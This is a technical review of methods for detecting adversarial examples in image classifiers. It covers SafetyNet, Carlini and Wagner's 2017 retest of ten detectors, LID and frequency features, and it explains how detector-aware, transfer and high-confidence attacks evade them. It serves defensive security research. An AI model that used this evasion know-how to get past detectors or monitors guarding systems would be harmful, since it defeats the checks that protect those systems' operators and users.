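This is weak evidence of transfer between attacks. The evolved pictures are not small alterations of clean ones, so they fall outside the usual definition of an adversarial example. Li and Li say the pictures were easy to detect because they look so unnatural, and in the plotted statistics they differ from clean images far more than L-BFGS images do. The result doesn't show how well the cascade would detect another attack that makes small changes.

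Another of their experiments suggests that the L-BFGS changes were fragile. After they replaced each pixel of the detected images with the average of its 3-by-3 neighbourhood, the network's top five guesses included the true label 73.0% of the time, up from almost never. The figure for the unaltered originals was 86.5%. The detector may have learned a fine pixel-level pattern that other attacks don't leave.

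### Discrete codes in SafetyNet

SafetyNet is based on the hypothesis that adversarial examples work by producing activation patterns that natural images do not produce. Lu and colleagues propose that these patterns occur in a network's late rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The final layer has never learned to handle these patterns, so its labels for them are unreliable.

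Lu and colleagues offer a theoretical reason why such patterns might exist. A ReLU network divides the space of possible images into a huge number of cells, most of which contain no training example. Training therefore does little to control the activations there, and some of them may be very large. An attack could reach such a cell with a small step and use the large activations to change the label. Lu and colleagues show that a network can represent such regions, but not that attacks on real networks reach them.

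To build the detector, they compare each late ReLU with one or more thresholds and record only which range its output falls in. One threshold gives a binary code and three give a code with four levels. The SVM then compares this code with codes that it stored in training. For binary codes that differ in h places, the squared distance is h, so a stored code has a weight proportional to

exp(−h / (2σ²)).

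With σ equal to 1, a stored code that differs from the input's code in 2 places has 37% of its full weight, and one that differs in 20 places has less than 0.01%. The detector therefore works much like a matcher, and Lu and colleagues expect an attacker to find it very hard to produce an acceptable code. This works only if the SVM's constant term makes it classify unfamiliar codes as adversarial.

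The experiments used a 32-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and VGG19 on ImageNet with all 1,000 classes. The fixed attacks were FGSM, DeepFool and two versions of BIM. When training and test used the same attack, the SVM did about as well as the neural detector of Metzen and colleagues. DeepFool was the hardest attack to detect, especially on ImageNet, where it could switch an image to one of many similar classes. Requiring DeepFool to push the true label out of the top five predictions made its images much easier to detect.

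SafetyNet has a second check because images that barely cross a class boundary are hard to detect. It divides the network's second-highest class probability by its highest and rejects the image if the ratio exceeds 0.25 on CIFAR-10 or 0.5 on ImageNet. This check alone rejects 7% of clean CIFAR-10 images and 11% of clean ImageNet images.

### The authors' own detector-aware attacks

Lu and colleagues also attacked the classifier and detector together. The table gives the share of all attacked CIFAR-10 images that fooled the classifier and passed the detector, with and without the confidence check:

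| Attack | SVM | SVM and check | Neural detector | Neural detector and check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 19.7% | 9.9% | 20.7% | 19.7% |
| L2 | 18.7% | 7.3% | 12.3% | 11.6% |
| FGSM | 6.9% | 3.4% | 1.9% | 1.2% |
| DeepFool | 22.0% | 8.3% | 96.2% | 35.4% |

Without the confidence check, the SVM was clearly better than the neural detector only against DeepFool. On ImageNet, the SVM let through a smaller share of adversarial examples than the neural detector under every attack, 13% to 45% without the check and 2% to 23% with it.

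These percentages overstate how well the SVM detected adversarial images. In the L2 attack on CIFAR-10, 70% of the images did not fool the classifier, so they counted as failed attacks whether or not the SVM detected them. The SVM missed 63% of the images that did fool the classifier, while the neural detector missed 31% of such images in the corresponding attack. The attack's low success rate against the SVM therefore came mostly from the search failing to change the classifier's label, although attacks on the classifier alone had reduced a similar network's accuracy to below 10%.

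### Checking photographs against depth maps

Lu and colleagues applied SafetyNet to a task they call SceneProof, in which a person proves that a photograph shows a real scene by submitting a depth map with it. The map records the distance to each part of the scene and is much harder to edit convincingly than the photograph. A classifier checks whether the two match.

The real pairs of photographs and depth maps came from a depth camera in living rooms and bedrooms. The researchers made fake pairs by swapping depth maps between photographs, shifting or rescaling them, pasting in regions, or predicting the depth from the photograph alone. They trained the classifier on 283,560 pairs, half of them real. It correctly classified 97.7% of real test pairs and 91.8% of fake ones.

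With one SVM on a late layer, SafetyNet flagged 89% of adversarial fakes and 81% of adversarial real pairs made with attacks used in training. It also flagged 17% of unattacked fakes and 12% of unattacked real pairs. Among kinds of fake absent from training, it flagged 79% of heavily compressed pairs but only 26% of pairs with an empty depth map, so unfamiliar inputs don't always produce codes that the SVM rejects. The compressed pairs count as fakes in SceneProof, but flagging an ordinary photograph that had been heavily compressed would be a false alarm.

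When an attacker who knew about the detector could alter only the depth map, 16.3% of fakes passed as real, compared with 9.7% without an attack. Using SVMs on three layers lowered these rates to 13.2% and 8.4%.

### What missing gradients establish

A detector without a useful gradient can still be easy to fool. Suppose it rounds a feature to 0 or 1 and flags every input that rounds to 1. The gradient is zero everywhere except at the jump, so gradient descent never changes the input. Yet lowering the feature from 0.51 to 0.49 gets the input past the detector. A failed search therefore rules out evasive inputs only if it would have found one had any existed.

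Li and Li argue that their minima, maxima and percentiles of each filter's outputs prevent gradient-based attacks, and that the best gradient-free method they had tried could handle only a few hundred variables, while an image for VGG16 has about 150,000. But except at ties, the maximum has a gradient, which is the gradient of the largest output. The same holds for minima and percentiles, and a linear SVM's gradient is constant. The cascade also helps the attacker, who needs to get past only one of its stages.

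SafetyNet hides gradients more thoroughly, since small changes in an activation usually leave the code unchanged. Lu and colleagues tried to compensate by attacking a smoothed version of the detector, but concede that smoothing can make it a poor approximation of the real one. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), addresses this problem with attacks that run the real defence but estimate its gradient from a smooth substitute. They found that running the substitute as well as taking its gradient was far less effective against one defence and completely ineffective against another. Of nine defences at a 2018 conference, seven relied on gradients that attackers could not use directly. The new attacks defeated six of these completely and the seventh partly. SafetyNet was not among the nine.

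Athalye and colleagues also list signs that a defence is merely blocking the attack's search. One is that attacks without access to the defence beat attacks with full access, which should be at least as strong. This happened in SafetyNet's SceneProof results. The gradient attack with full access to a single-SVM SafetyNet got 3.7% of real pairs labelled fake without detection, while examples made on a different network, a ResNet, achieved 27.2%. The gap was smaller for the neural detector, at 21.9% and 31.3%. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) point out in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that a detector that shows none of these signs could still have the problem.

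Han and Rubinstein (2017), in *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks*, had already measured the effect on RBF SVMs that classified MNIST digits. Gradient descent fooled an SVM with a narrow kernel on about 24% of digits. It reduced the score of the current class without necessarily raising another class above it. They then followed the gradient of the ratio between the two highest class scores and fooled the same SVM on 100% of digits with changes of about the same size, which showed that gradient descent had missed evasive inputs that existed. The ratio method doesn't work on an SVM with only two classes, so it would not break SafetyNet's detector directly.

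Lu and colleagues also sketch a proof that attacking SafetyNet is intractable. They consider an attacker who wants an image with a prescribed code, and show that the set of suitable images can be disconnected. Searching such a set is hard in the worst case, but so is finding an ordinary adversarial example for a neural network, which attackers routinely do. An attacker can also use any code the SVM accepts, rather than a prescribed one.

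Hashemi, Cusack and Keller (2018) later tested SafetyNet with a detector-aware attack in *Stochastic Substitute Training*. They rebuilt it on MNIST because its code was unpublished, and included the confidence check. Their detector was 95% accurate. The attack used the outputs of the classifier and the detector but not their parameters, and it succeeded on 98 of 100 images. The average L2 change was 3.37, about twice the 1.57 needed against an unprotected MNIST network. SafetyNet therefore probably made the attacker's changes larger, but it rarely prevented the attack from succeeding. This test doesn't settle how the original would do on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, but it refutes the general claim that hiding the gradients makes the design hard to defeat.

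### SVMs and neural networks compared

Li and Li trained their SVMs on 2,000 adversarial images, far fewer than the 45,000 that Metzen and colleagues used for their neural detector on CIFAR-10. They used statistics of the activations to avoid the overfitting that comes from training on the activations directly. A linear SVM on a few hundred statistics probably needs less data than a convolutional network, but the two groups used different images, attacks and features, and neither reported how accuracy changed with the amount of training data.

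The shape of a detector's boundary depends more on its design than on whether it is an SVM or a neural network. A linear SVM's boundary is as easy to follow with gradients as any detector's. SafetyNet's boundary is hard to follow because it uses a narrow kernel and discrete codes, and a neural network that took the same codes as input would also lack a usable gradient with respect to the pixels.

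SafetyNet's best result against the neural detector was that its SVM kept more of its accuracy on other attacks when both detectors were trained on an L∞ attack on CIFAR-10. Lu and colleagues attribute this to the codes, which discard small differences that might distract a classifier. That is plausible, but the detectors differed in both input and classifier type. Training a neural network on the codes and an SVM on the original activations would show which of the two made the difference.

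## May 2017: ten detectors retested with stronger attacks

In May 2017, Carlini and Wagner, at the University of California, Berkeley, retested ten detection schemes from seven papers. Most of the original tests used weak attacks such as FGSM and JSMA. Several schemes did badly against a stronger attack even when the attacker ignored the detector, and all ten failed when the attacker took it into account. A measured difference between clean and adversarial inputs can therefore disappear when an attacker tries to remove it.

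### The schemes and the measure

Carlini and Wagner took the first seven papers that proposed detectors. They wanted to know which reported properties belong to adversarial examples in general and which come from the attacks that researchers had happened to use. The ten schemes were of four kinds:

- **Trained classifiers:** the outlier class of Grosse and colleagues, the pixel network of Gong and colleagues, and the hidden-layer network of Metzen and colleagues.
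- **Principal components:** a pixel-based detector by Hendrycks and Gimpel, a classifier by Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal that takes only an image's first few components, and Li and Li's cascade of SVMs.
- **Distributions:** the MMD test of Grosse and colleagues, and a density score by Feinman and colleagues.
- **Stability of the label:** a second scheme by Feinman and colleagues that adds randomness to the network, and one by Li and Li that blurs the image.

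The attacked classifiers correctly classified 99.4% of clean MNIST digits and 91.5% of clean CIFAR-10 photographs. Seven of the ten detectors had no public code, so Carlini and Wagner rebuilt them. A rebuilt detector can be worse than the original, which matters most for Metzen and colleagues' network because it was difficult to train and its training was very sensitive to settings.

All the attacks were targeted and used the L2 form of C&W. C&W sets no fixed limit on the size of the change, so it nearly always succeeds against an unprotected model, and the useful measure is how large a change it makes. Without a detector, the mean L2 change was 2.05 on MNIST and 0.169 on CIFAR-10. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, 0.169 is less than one brightness unit out of 255. A detector is useful if it forces the attacker to make changes large enough for people to notice.

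### Attackers who ignore the detector

On MNIST, the trained classifiers passed the easiest test. Carlini and Wagner trained the outlier class and the pixel network on C&W examples and then attacked the unprotected model. The outlier class detected 98.5% of the new examples, and the model classified half of the rest correctly. The pixel network detected 98%.

On CIFAR-10, these designs caught 70% of the attacks but also flagged 40% of clean images. Those rates give 65% accuracy on balanced data and guarantee only that the total variation distance is at least 0.3. Carlini and Wagner note that neither design was claimed to work on CIFAR-10, but Gong and colleagues had reported accuracies of 99% and 100% on that dataset against FGSM. The stronger attack accounts for at least part of the drop.

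The hidden-layer network failed in the same way. The rebuilt version detected FGSM and JSMA examples 99% of the time. Against C&W, the best version Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% and flagged 28% of clean images. If 1% of inputs were adversarial, fewer than 3% of its alarms would be correct.

Li and Li's cascade did even worse, although it was trained on C&W examples. On MNIST, its first stage caught 62% of attacks and flagged 37% of clean digits.

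Blurring worked better at first. Li and Li's 3-by-3 averaging restored the correct label for 80% of C&W examples on MNIST. An attacker could defeat the blur by making the model more confident in the wrong label, but this required changes about three times as large.

The randomness scheme of Feinman and colleagues uses dropout, which switches off a random selection of neurons. It runs the network 30 times with different selections and flags the input if the predictions vary too much. On MNIST, it caught 96% of FGSM and JSMA examples with under 1% false alarms, but only 75% of C&W examples. On CIFAR-10, it caught 95% of C&W examples, the best result on that dataset in this round.

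### Two measures of distribution that missed the attack

Grosse and colleagues' MMD test had needed 50 to 100 MNIST digits to detect FGSM and JSMA reliably. Carlini and Wagner ran the test on 100 digits altered with the C&W attack, and it did not reject the hypothesis that they came from the clean distribution. The result was the same when they used all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images.

Carlini and Wagner conclude that statistical tests will not detect adversarial examples without significant modification, since MMD is among the most powerful tests for high-dimensional data. The CIFAR-10 result is strong evidence against this test, but no evidence that the clean and adversarial distributions are close. On the same dataset, the hidden-layer network separated C&W examples from clean images well enough to imply a total variation distance of at least about 0.53. Later work with learned kernels confirmed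 that the Gaussian kernel was poorly suited to detecting the difference.

The density score compares an input's activations in the last hidden layer with those of training images that share the label the model assigned to it. An input close to many of them gets a high score, and the detector flags low scores. This worked on MNIST against an attacker who did not try to evade it. But on CIFAR-10, the adversarial image scored higher than its original 80% of the time, so the detector would tend to reject clean images rather than adversarial ones.

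A classifier trained on the same score could in principle learn to flag high values instead. But the 80% figure doesn't show how well such a classifier would do, because it comes from comparing each altered image with its original, which a detector never sees.

### The border pixels of MNIST

The detector in *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) whitened each image by expressing it in terms of its principal components and dividing each coefficient by its standard deviation on training images. Clean and adversarial images had similar coefficients on the early components, where images vary a lot, but adversarial images had much larger coefficients on the last components. The detector used only the variance of those late coefficients. On MNIST, it ranked every adversarial digit above every clean one, an ROC-AUC of 1, and every FGSM digit lay more than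 10 billion standard deviations from the clean average.

Carlini and Wagner attributed this large gap to how the dataset was made. Its makers centred each digit on a larger grid, so the pixels along the border are almost always exactly 0. The last principal components consist mostly of these pixels. The last 74 of the 784 components together account for less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variance in the training images, so the standard deviation along any of them is below 10⁻¹⁵ of the overall spread. Hendrycks and Gimpel measured components 700 to 784, which include all 74. Dividing by such a small standard deviation turns even the faintest grey in a corner into a huge value.

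C&W, like most attacks, makes some border pixels slightly positive, so the detector was checking whether the edge of the picture was black. That works on those two sets of images, but an attacker can leave the border unchanged, and the detector would wrongly flag a clean digit with a speck of dust in one corner.

CIFAR-10 images have no such border, and Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference between clean CIFAR-10 images and C&W examples. Hendrycks and Gimpel had reported an ROC-AUC of 0.928 on CIFAR-10 against an iterative attack and 1 against FGSM. The results most likely differ because of the attack, since C&W searches for a much smaller change than FGSM makes.

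Any detector that takes MNIST pixels as input could have learned the same shortcut, including the outlier class and Gong and colleagues' network. This may partly explain why both did much better on MNIST than on CIFAR-10 against the same attack. None of these studies tested this by blanking out the border.

Bhagoji and colleagues had reasoned from the same pattern that if adversarial examples depend on the late components, a classifier that discards those components should be hard to fool. Carlini and Wagner tested this with 26 fully connected networks that kept between 9 and 784 components. The hardest to fool kept 25, and fooling it took changes nearly three times as large as fooling the one that kept all 784. Yet almost any undefended convolutional network was even harder to fool, and more accurate. Putting the same filter in front of a convolutional network didn't help, so although attacks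 had been using the late components, they could succeed without them.

### Attackers who take the detector into account

Metzen and colleagues had already brought their own network close to chance by attacking classifier and detector together. Carlini and Wagner did the same with a stronger search, fitted to each scheme and using the detector's parameters. The mean L2 changes were:

| Scheme | Images | No detector | With the scheme | Increase |
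|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier class | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.26 | 10% |
| Pixel network | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.31 | 13% |
| Hidden-layer network | CIFAR-10 | 0.169 | 0.227 | 34% |
| Dropout | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.68 | 80% |
| Density score | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.81 | 86% |

The attack succeeded every time against the outlier class and the pixel network. On CIFAR-10, those two defenses increased the change the attack needed by less than 5%. The hidden-layer network increased it by 34%, but that took the average change from about 0.8 to about 1 brightness unit per pixel value, which is still too small to see. Blurring added no protection because a blur is a convolutional layer, which the attack can treat as part of the model.

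Earlier in the tests, these detectors had caught at least 98% of the attacks on MNIST. Carlini and Wagner rank networks trained to spot adversarial examples as the least effective of the schemes. They don't find this surprising, because if a small change can fool one classifier, a small change can probably fool two.

Dropout held up best. On MNIST, getting past it required a change of 3.68, which people could begin to notice. Carlini and Wagner call this the largest change that any scheme required, but their own figure for the density score on MNIST is higher. On CIFAR-10, by their account, the required change rose roughly fivefold, to 1.1, but was still invisible. An input that gets past dropout has to fool many random versions of the network at once, which is about as hard as fooling a network the attacker has never seen. Carlini and Wagner describe dropout as the only scheme they did not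 completely break, and randomness as the most promising direction for further work.

Carlini and Wagner's first attack on the dropout detector failed, and the detector still caught 60% of the examples. The combined objective varied too widely in size for gradient descent to handle, and once they replaced it, the attack succeeded 98% of the time. Hendrycks and Gimpel had taken a similar failure as a good sign for their detector. Their detector-aware search could not produce a single adversarial digit with a normal variance on the late components, and it failed on 92% of CIFAR-10 images. Carlini and Wagner made such digits by changing only the early components.

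Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) call robustness a "negative goal" in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* because the defender has to show that no attack works. The defender can only report on the attacks that somebody has tried.

### Who moves last

The logic behind these results doesn't depend on images or on C&W. With P and Q again the clean and adversarial distributions, write s(D, Q) for detector D's true positive rate minus its false positive rate, which at best equals the total variation distance. A measured divergence therefore supports a claim of this form:

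*For this attack Q, there is a detector D that makes s(D, Q) high.*

A defender has to install D first and let the attacker respond, so the defender needs a much stronger claim:

*There is a detector D that makes s(D, Q) high for every attack Q available to the attacker.*

An experiment with one attack Q₀ estimates max_D s(D, Q₀), where s(D, Q) measures how well detector D detects attack Q. Security depends on max_D min_Q s(D, Q), which cannot exceed the first quantity because the minimum is over all attacks, including Q₀. It can be far smaller, even if each attack is easy to detect on its own.

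Suppose a feature takes whole-number values from 1 to 100, all equally common among clean inputs, and an attacker can give an adversarial example any of these values. An attack that always produces 37 is at a total variation distance of 0.99 from the clean distribution, and a detector that flags 37 catches every adversarial example it produces while flagging only 1% of clean inputs. An attack that always produces any other single value can be detected equally well. But once the defender has chosen which values to flag, the attacker can switch to another. Each time the defender retrains on a new attack, the detector flags one more value and another 1% of clean inputs, so it can catch every possible attack only by flagging every clean input.

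The attacker in this example can also choose a value at random each time, which reproduces the clean distribution exactly. More generally, if the defender may flag inputs with some probability and the number of possible attacks is finite, then by von Neumann's minimax theorem the best guaranteed value of s equals the smallest total variation distance between P and any *mixture* of the attacks. This distance would justify a detector, but measuring it requires searching over everything an attacker could do. The distance to one attack is an upper limit on the guarantee, but it doesn't show how far below that limit the guarantee lies.

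Good detectors may still be possible. If every successful attack had to leave the same trace, one detector could look for that trace, and it wouldn't matter whether the attack was designed before or after the detector. After testing ten detectors, Carlini and Wagner conclude that no known intrinsic property separates adversarial examples from ordinary images. This finding is empirical, so a new detector could overturn it.

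Defences proposed since then have also fared poorly. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes a persistent cycle in which researchers propose defences and detector-aware or similarly tailored attacks break them, with the 2017 retest as an early case. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen defences they examined.

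Athalye and colleagues define an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is completely specified, and compare it to a final evaluation on test data. If the defender then changes the detector, the old result no longer counts. Attackers can also choose a different attack for each image. If one attack gets past the detector on half the images and another gets past it on the other half, each looks 50% effective, but an attacker who tries both always succeeds. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend taking the detector's worst result for each image before averaging.

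*Learning to Verify* reports how well a detector built with all this in mind worked in November 2026. The method trains a second copy of the classifier, the verifier, on attacks that try to fool both networks, and rejects an input when the verifier gives little support to the classifier's label. With about 5% false alarms on CIFAR-10, about 57% of successful detector-aware attacks still evaded the detector when the L∞ budget was the same as in training. The result was similar for the kind of attack used in training and for two other kinds. Under an L2 version of C&W, 96% evaded the detector.

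The L2 result may be due as much to the size of the change as to its shape. The L2 limit was 3.0, but shifting every value in a CIFAR-10 image by the full L∞ budget of 8/255 produces an L2 change of only 1.74. The same shift produces an L2 change of about 5.2 in STL-10 photographs, which are usually 96 by 96 pixels, so the L2 limit was tighter on that dataset. There, 38% of L2 attacks passed, compared with 51% of L∞ attacks.

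### Attackers who don't know the detector

One objection is that real attackers hardly ever have a detector's parameters and may not know it exists. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, argue that attackers get past machine-learning systems with simple tactics, and that practitioners have therefore not prioritised defences against adversarial examples. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same case for network intrusion detection systems. Outsiders can't see such a model's gradients, and the system isn't built to answer their queries.

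Survey data give the objection some support. For *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024) asked 271 practitioners what outsiders could access. Grosse also led the outlier-class study. An attack using the model's parameters requires access to both the model and its inputs, and only 4.1% of respondents reported that third parties had both. Without the requirement of access to the model, the share rose to 34.6%. Nearly half said outsiders could not query their model.

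Carlini and Wagner replied that the attacker doesn't need the parameters. They split the MNIST training data in half, trained one model with an outlier class on each half, and used full knowledge of one model to attack it. The resulting examples fooled the other model 98% of the time.

However, the mean L2 change was 5.3, more than twice what an attacker who knew the parameters needed, and well above the 3.81 at which Carlini and Wagner say people begin to notice. On these figures, hiding the classifier from the attacker did make the attack more visible, but the outlier class contributed almost nothing. The same experiment on models with no defence also gave 98% success, with a change of 5.1.

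Keeping the detector secret gives less protection when the attacker knows the classifier. Examples made against one copy of the hidden-layer network got past a separately trained copy 84% of the time, and 98% of the time with changes 28% larger. (Carlini and Wagner give these figures for MNIST, but they had rebuilt that detector for CIFAR-10, so the dataset name may be a mistake.) For the density score, an attacker with a separate 5% of the training data did as well as one who knew everything. For dropout, 90% of examples transferred between models, or 98% with a mean change of 4.23.

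These results explain why a detector's parameters make a poor secret. Carlini and colleagues accept that a defender may keep something hidden, as cryptographers hide keys, if the secret is easy to replace and nobody can extract it by querying the system. A defender can replace a detector's parameters by retraining it, but this doesn't help if inputs that pass the old detector also pass the new one. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) grants that hiding a design can make an attacker's work harder, but repeats the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs's warning that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works.

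The transfer results don't fully answer the objection, because the attacker still knew what kind of detector was in place and how to train one. The tests in which the attacker ignores the detector are the relevant ones for somebody who knows nothing about it. Some detection rates there were good, at 98% or more on MNIST for the outlier class and the pixel network, and 95% on CIFAR-10 for dropout. Carlini and Wagner included those tests only to show that some schemes fail even there. Carlini and colleagues report that Carlini and Wagner both now regret not saying so, and ask others not to cite the paper in support of testing against unaware attackers. Tramèr and colleagues write that "defending against a naïve attacker is not hard".

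How much that matters depends on why somebody wants a detector. A researcher studying a model's worst-case behaviour has no reason to limit what the attacker knows. The objection is reasonable for a company protecting a real system, but it also weakens the case for the detector. If attackers don't compute gradients, there are few gradient-based adversarial examples to catch, and *A No-Defense Defense* concludes that most defences against them have drawbacks that outweigh their benefits. A detector trained on fixed attacks is worth having only against an attacker who can build adversarial examples for the model but doesn't know about the detector or won't make the extra effort to evade it.

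## Classifiers trained on density, distance and frequency features, 2017 to 2026

Gong and colleagues and Metzen and colleagues let a neural network learn the difference between clean and adversarial images. Other researchers started from a theory of what should differ, computed a few features that measure it, and trained a simple classifier on them. Most relied on Tanay and Griffin's view that adversarial examples lie slightly off the low-dimensional surface that natural images occupy. These detectors often reach an ROC-AUC above 0.95 on attacks that don't adapt to the detector, sometimes including attacks absent from the training data. The scores fall when attackers target the chosen features, in several cases to chance or below.

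### Density and dropout uncertainty

Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, computed two numbers for each image. These are the density and dropout scores that Carlini and Wagner retested in May 2017. For the density score, write φ(x) for the activations in the model's last hidden layer, and let t be the label that the model gives to x. The score adds up the similarity between x and every training image xᵢ of class t:

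K(x) = Σ exp(−‖φ(x) − φ(xᵢ)‖² / σ²).

An altered 7 that the model labels a 3 should score low, because its activations lie some way from those of real 3s.

The second number, the uncertainty, is the variance of each class's output over 50 dropout runs, averaged over the classes.

A logistic regression turns the two scores into a probability that the image is adversarial:

1 / (1 + e^(−(w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + b))),

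where z₁ and z₂ are the scores after rescaling to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. With only three parameters to fit, the boundary is a straight line.

Feinman and colleagues also put images with random noise in the clean group, using about as much noise as the attack had added, so a detector that only recognised noise would have done badly. On CIFAR-10 the ROC-AUC was 0.72 for FGSM and 0.92 for the L0 version of C&W. For BIM it was 0.81 when the attack stopped at the first wrong label and 0.95 when the attack ran well past that point.

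The long version of the BIM attack shows why the detector needed both uncertainty and density scores. The attack left the model more certain of the wrong label than it had been of the right one, so uncertainty rose in only 4% of CIFAR-10 images. Density fell in 98.8% of them, so the detector could use density instead.

Feinman and colleagues trained their classifier on every attack they tested, so their results don't show how it would handle a new one, although they described the method as oblivious to the attack algorithm. The density score can rise or fall depending on the attack. The L0 version of C&W lowered it in 92% of CIFAR-10 images, while in Carlini and Wagner's retest the L2 version raised it in 80%.

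### Local intrinsic dimensionality

Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, argued that density doesn't capture how a point's neighbours are arranged. They illustrated this with a normal point and an adversarial point that each had 50 neighbours, the same average distance to them and the same kernel density. Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) was 1.53 for the normal point and 4.36 for the adversarial one.

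LID measures how fast the number of neighbours grows with distance. If data fill a line evenly, doubling the radius around a point doubles the number of neighbours within that radius. On a plane the number quadruples, and in m dimensions it grows by a factor of 2^m. If F(r) is the share of the data within distance r of the point, LID is the limit of r·F′(r)/F(r) as r shrinks to zero. When F(r) is proportional to r^m, LID equals m.

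In practice Ma and colleagues estimated LID from the distances r₁ ≤ … ≤ r_k to the k nearest clean examples:

LID(x) = −[ (1/k) · Σ log(rᵢ / r_k) ]⁻¹.

Suppose x and four clean points lie on a line, with the points at distances 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 from x. The average logarithm is −0.59, so the LID estimate is 1.7. (The true value is 1, but four neighbours give only a rough estimate.) If x moves one unit perpendicular to the line, the distances become 1.03, 1.12, 1.25 and 1.41, and the estimate rises to 5.9 because the neighbours are now all at nearly the same distance, as they would be in a space of many dimensions. If x moves only 0.1 off the line, the estimate stays below 1.8. LID therefore rises noticeably only when x moves off the clean data by a distance that is large compared with the spacing of the neighbours.

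For each image, the detector finds the 20 or 30 nearest neighbours in a random batch of 100 clean training images. It repeats this with the activations of every layer and passes the resulting features, 26 on the CIFAR-10 network, to a logistic regression. Noisy images again count as clean.

Ma and colleagues also ran the cross-attack test that was missing from the earlier study. They trained each detector on FGM, a one-step gradient attack closely related to FGSM, and tested it on four others. The ROC-AUC values on CIFAR-10 were:

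| Feature and training attack | FGM | BIM, early stop | BIM, 50 steps | JSMA | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density, same attack | 0.649 | 0.684 | 0.987 | 0.858 | 0.914 |
| Density, FGM | 0.649 | 0.692 | 0.897 | 0.857 | 0.912 |
| Dropout, same attack | 0.705 | 0.816 | 0.973 | 0.874 | 0.914 |
| Dropout, FGM | 0.705 | 0.817 | 0.027 | 0.868 | 0.913 |
| LID, same attack | 0.824 | 0.825 | 0.998 | 0.959 | 0.989 |
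| LID, FGM | 0.824 | 0.823 | 0.916 | 0.899 | 0.933 |

LID had the highest score in nearly every comparison. The LID detector trained on FGM examples did better on C&W examples than on FGM ones, which Ma and colleagues took as a sign that different attacks lead to regions with similar dimensional properties.

For density and dropout, the small differences between rows are weak evidence that the detectors transfer between attacks. ROC-AUC doesn't depend on the threshold, so with a single feature, training can change the score only by deciding whether high or low values count as adversarial. A detector trained on another attack must therefore either match the original score or have a score of 1 minus the original. The 0.897 for density is therefore probably a misprint for 0.987. The dropout score reversed on the 50-step BIM, from 0.973 to 0.027. Dropout uncertainty is above the clean range for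 FGM images and below it for long-run BIM images, so no single cut-off catches both.

### Confident mistakes defeat LID

Ma and colleagues also tested an attack designed to evade the detector, adding a term to C&W that lowers LID at the layer just before the output. The attack failed on every MNIST image and on 95.7% of CIFAR-10 images, even when the detector used only that layer. They concluded that targeting LID does not make detection harder.

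*On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces* (Lu, Chen and Yu, 2018) recounts how Athalye and colleagues got past the same detector within months without needing to lower LID. They raised the margin κ in the C&W attack, which made the model more confident of the wrong label. Ma and colleagues had trained and tested the detector at κ = 0. Their targeted search had failed to find inputs that pass the detector, although such inputs existed.

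Lu, Chen and Yu tried the obvious fix of training on confident examples as well. They gave the detector training examples from the same attack and at the same κ as in the test. On CIFAR-10 it caught 89% of C&W examples at κ = 0, but 43% at κ = 20 and 40% at κ = 40. When they trained one detector on five values of κ together, it caught no more than 45% at any of them, and half as many as before at κ = 0.

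Lu, Chen and Yu were surprised that five times as many adversarial examples made the detector worse. One possible explanation is that a barely misclassified image has neighbours from several classes, which raises its LID, while a confidently misclassified one is surrounded by images of a single class. Logistic regression has only one flat boundary, which may not be able to put both kinds of image on the same side.

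They also used an elastic-net attack, which extends C&W by penalising the sum of the absolute pixel changes. On CIFAR-10, one version escaped a detector trained on that same attack 57% of the time, even at a κ of 0. On MNIST, they made elastic-net examples on a different network at a κ of 40. About 68% of these fooled the protected model and passed its detector.

### Mahalanobis distance and the frequency spectrum

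The Mahalanobis distance also measures how unusual a set of activations is, but it takes account of how much each direction normally varies. For activations z, with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ over clean images, it is

M(x) = √( (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ) ).

Suppose two activations are uncorrelated and have standard deviations of 1 and 0.01. A shift of 0.05 in the first gives a distance of 0.05, and the same shift in the second gives a distance of 5. The measure is thus very sensitive to small shifts in directions where clean images hardly vary, which is where Li and Li found traces of adversarial examples. It also shares a weakness with Hendrycks and Gimpel's MNIST detector, in which a harmless speck could produce a very large value.

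A 2018 detector measured the Mahalanobis distance from an input to the nearest class at each layer of the network, using a separate mean for each class and one covariance matrix shared by all classes. A logistic regression then combined the distances from the layers. Under a normal distribution, the log density is −M²/2 plus a constant, where M is the Mahalanobis distance, so the distance is effectively a density score with a smooth, fixed shape. Feinman and colleagues had instead estimated density by summing a kernel centred on each training image.

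Frequency features use the Fourier transform, which rewrites an image as a sum of wave patterns, from slow changes in brightness across the whole picture to rapid changes between neighbouring pixels. Natural photographs consist mostly of slow waves. Shifting each pixel of a 32-by-32 greyscale image up or down at random by ε adds noise with a typical size of 32ε at every frequency. This noise stands out among the fast waves, where the photograph contributes little. If the shifts alternate like a chessboard, the whole change appears at a single frequency, with a size of 1,024ε.

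The full frequency transform can be reversed, so it leaves the total variation distance between clean and adversarial images unchanged. Detectors usually keep only the strength of each frequency, or a few summaries such as the nine spectral features in FeatureLens. That may lose part of the difference, but a small classifier can easily find what remains. Vashagh and Razavi-Far cite a more recent detector that amplifies high frequencies so that it depends less on the protected model's internal features. Sensor noise and sharpening also add high-frequency content, and an attacker can confine the perturbation to low frequencies, so a strong spectral trace is evidence of only one kind of alteration, which may not be an attack.

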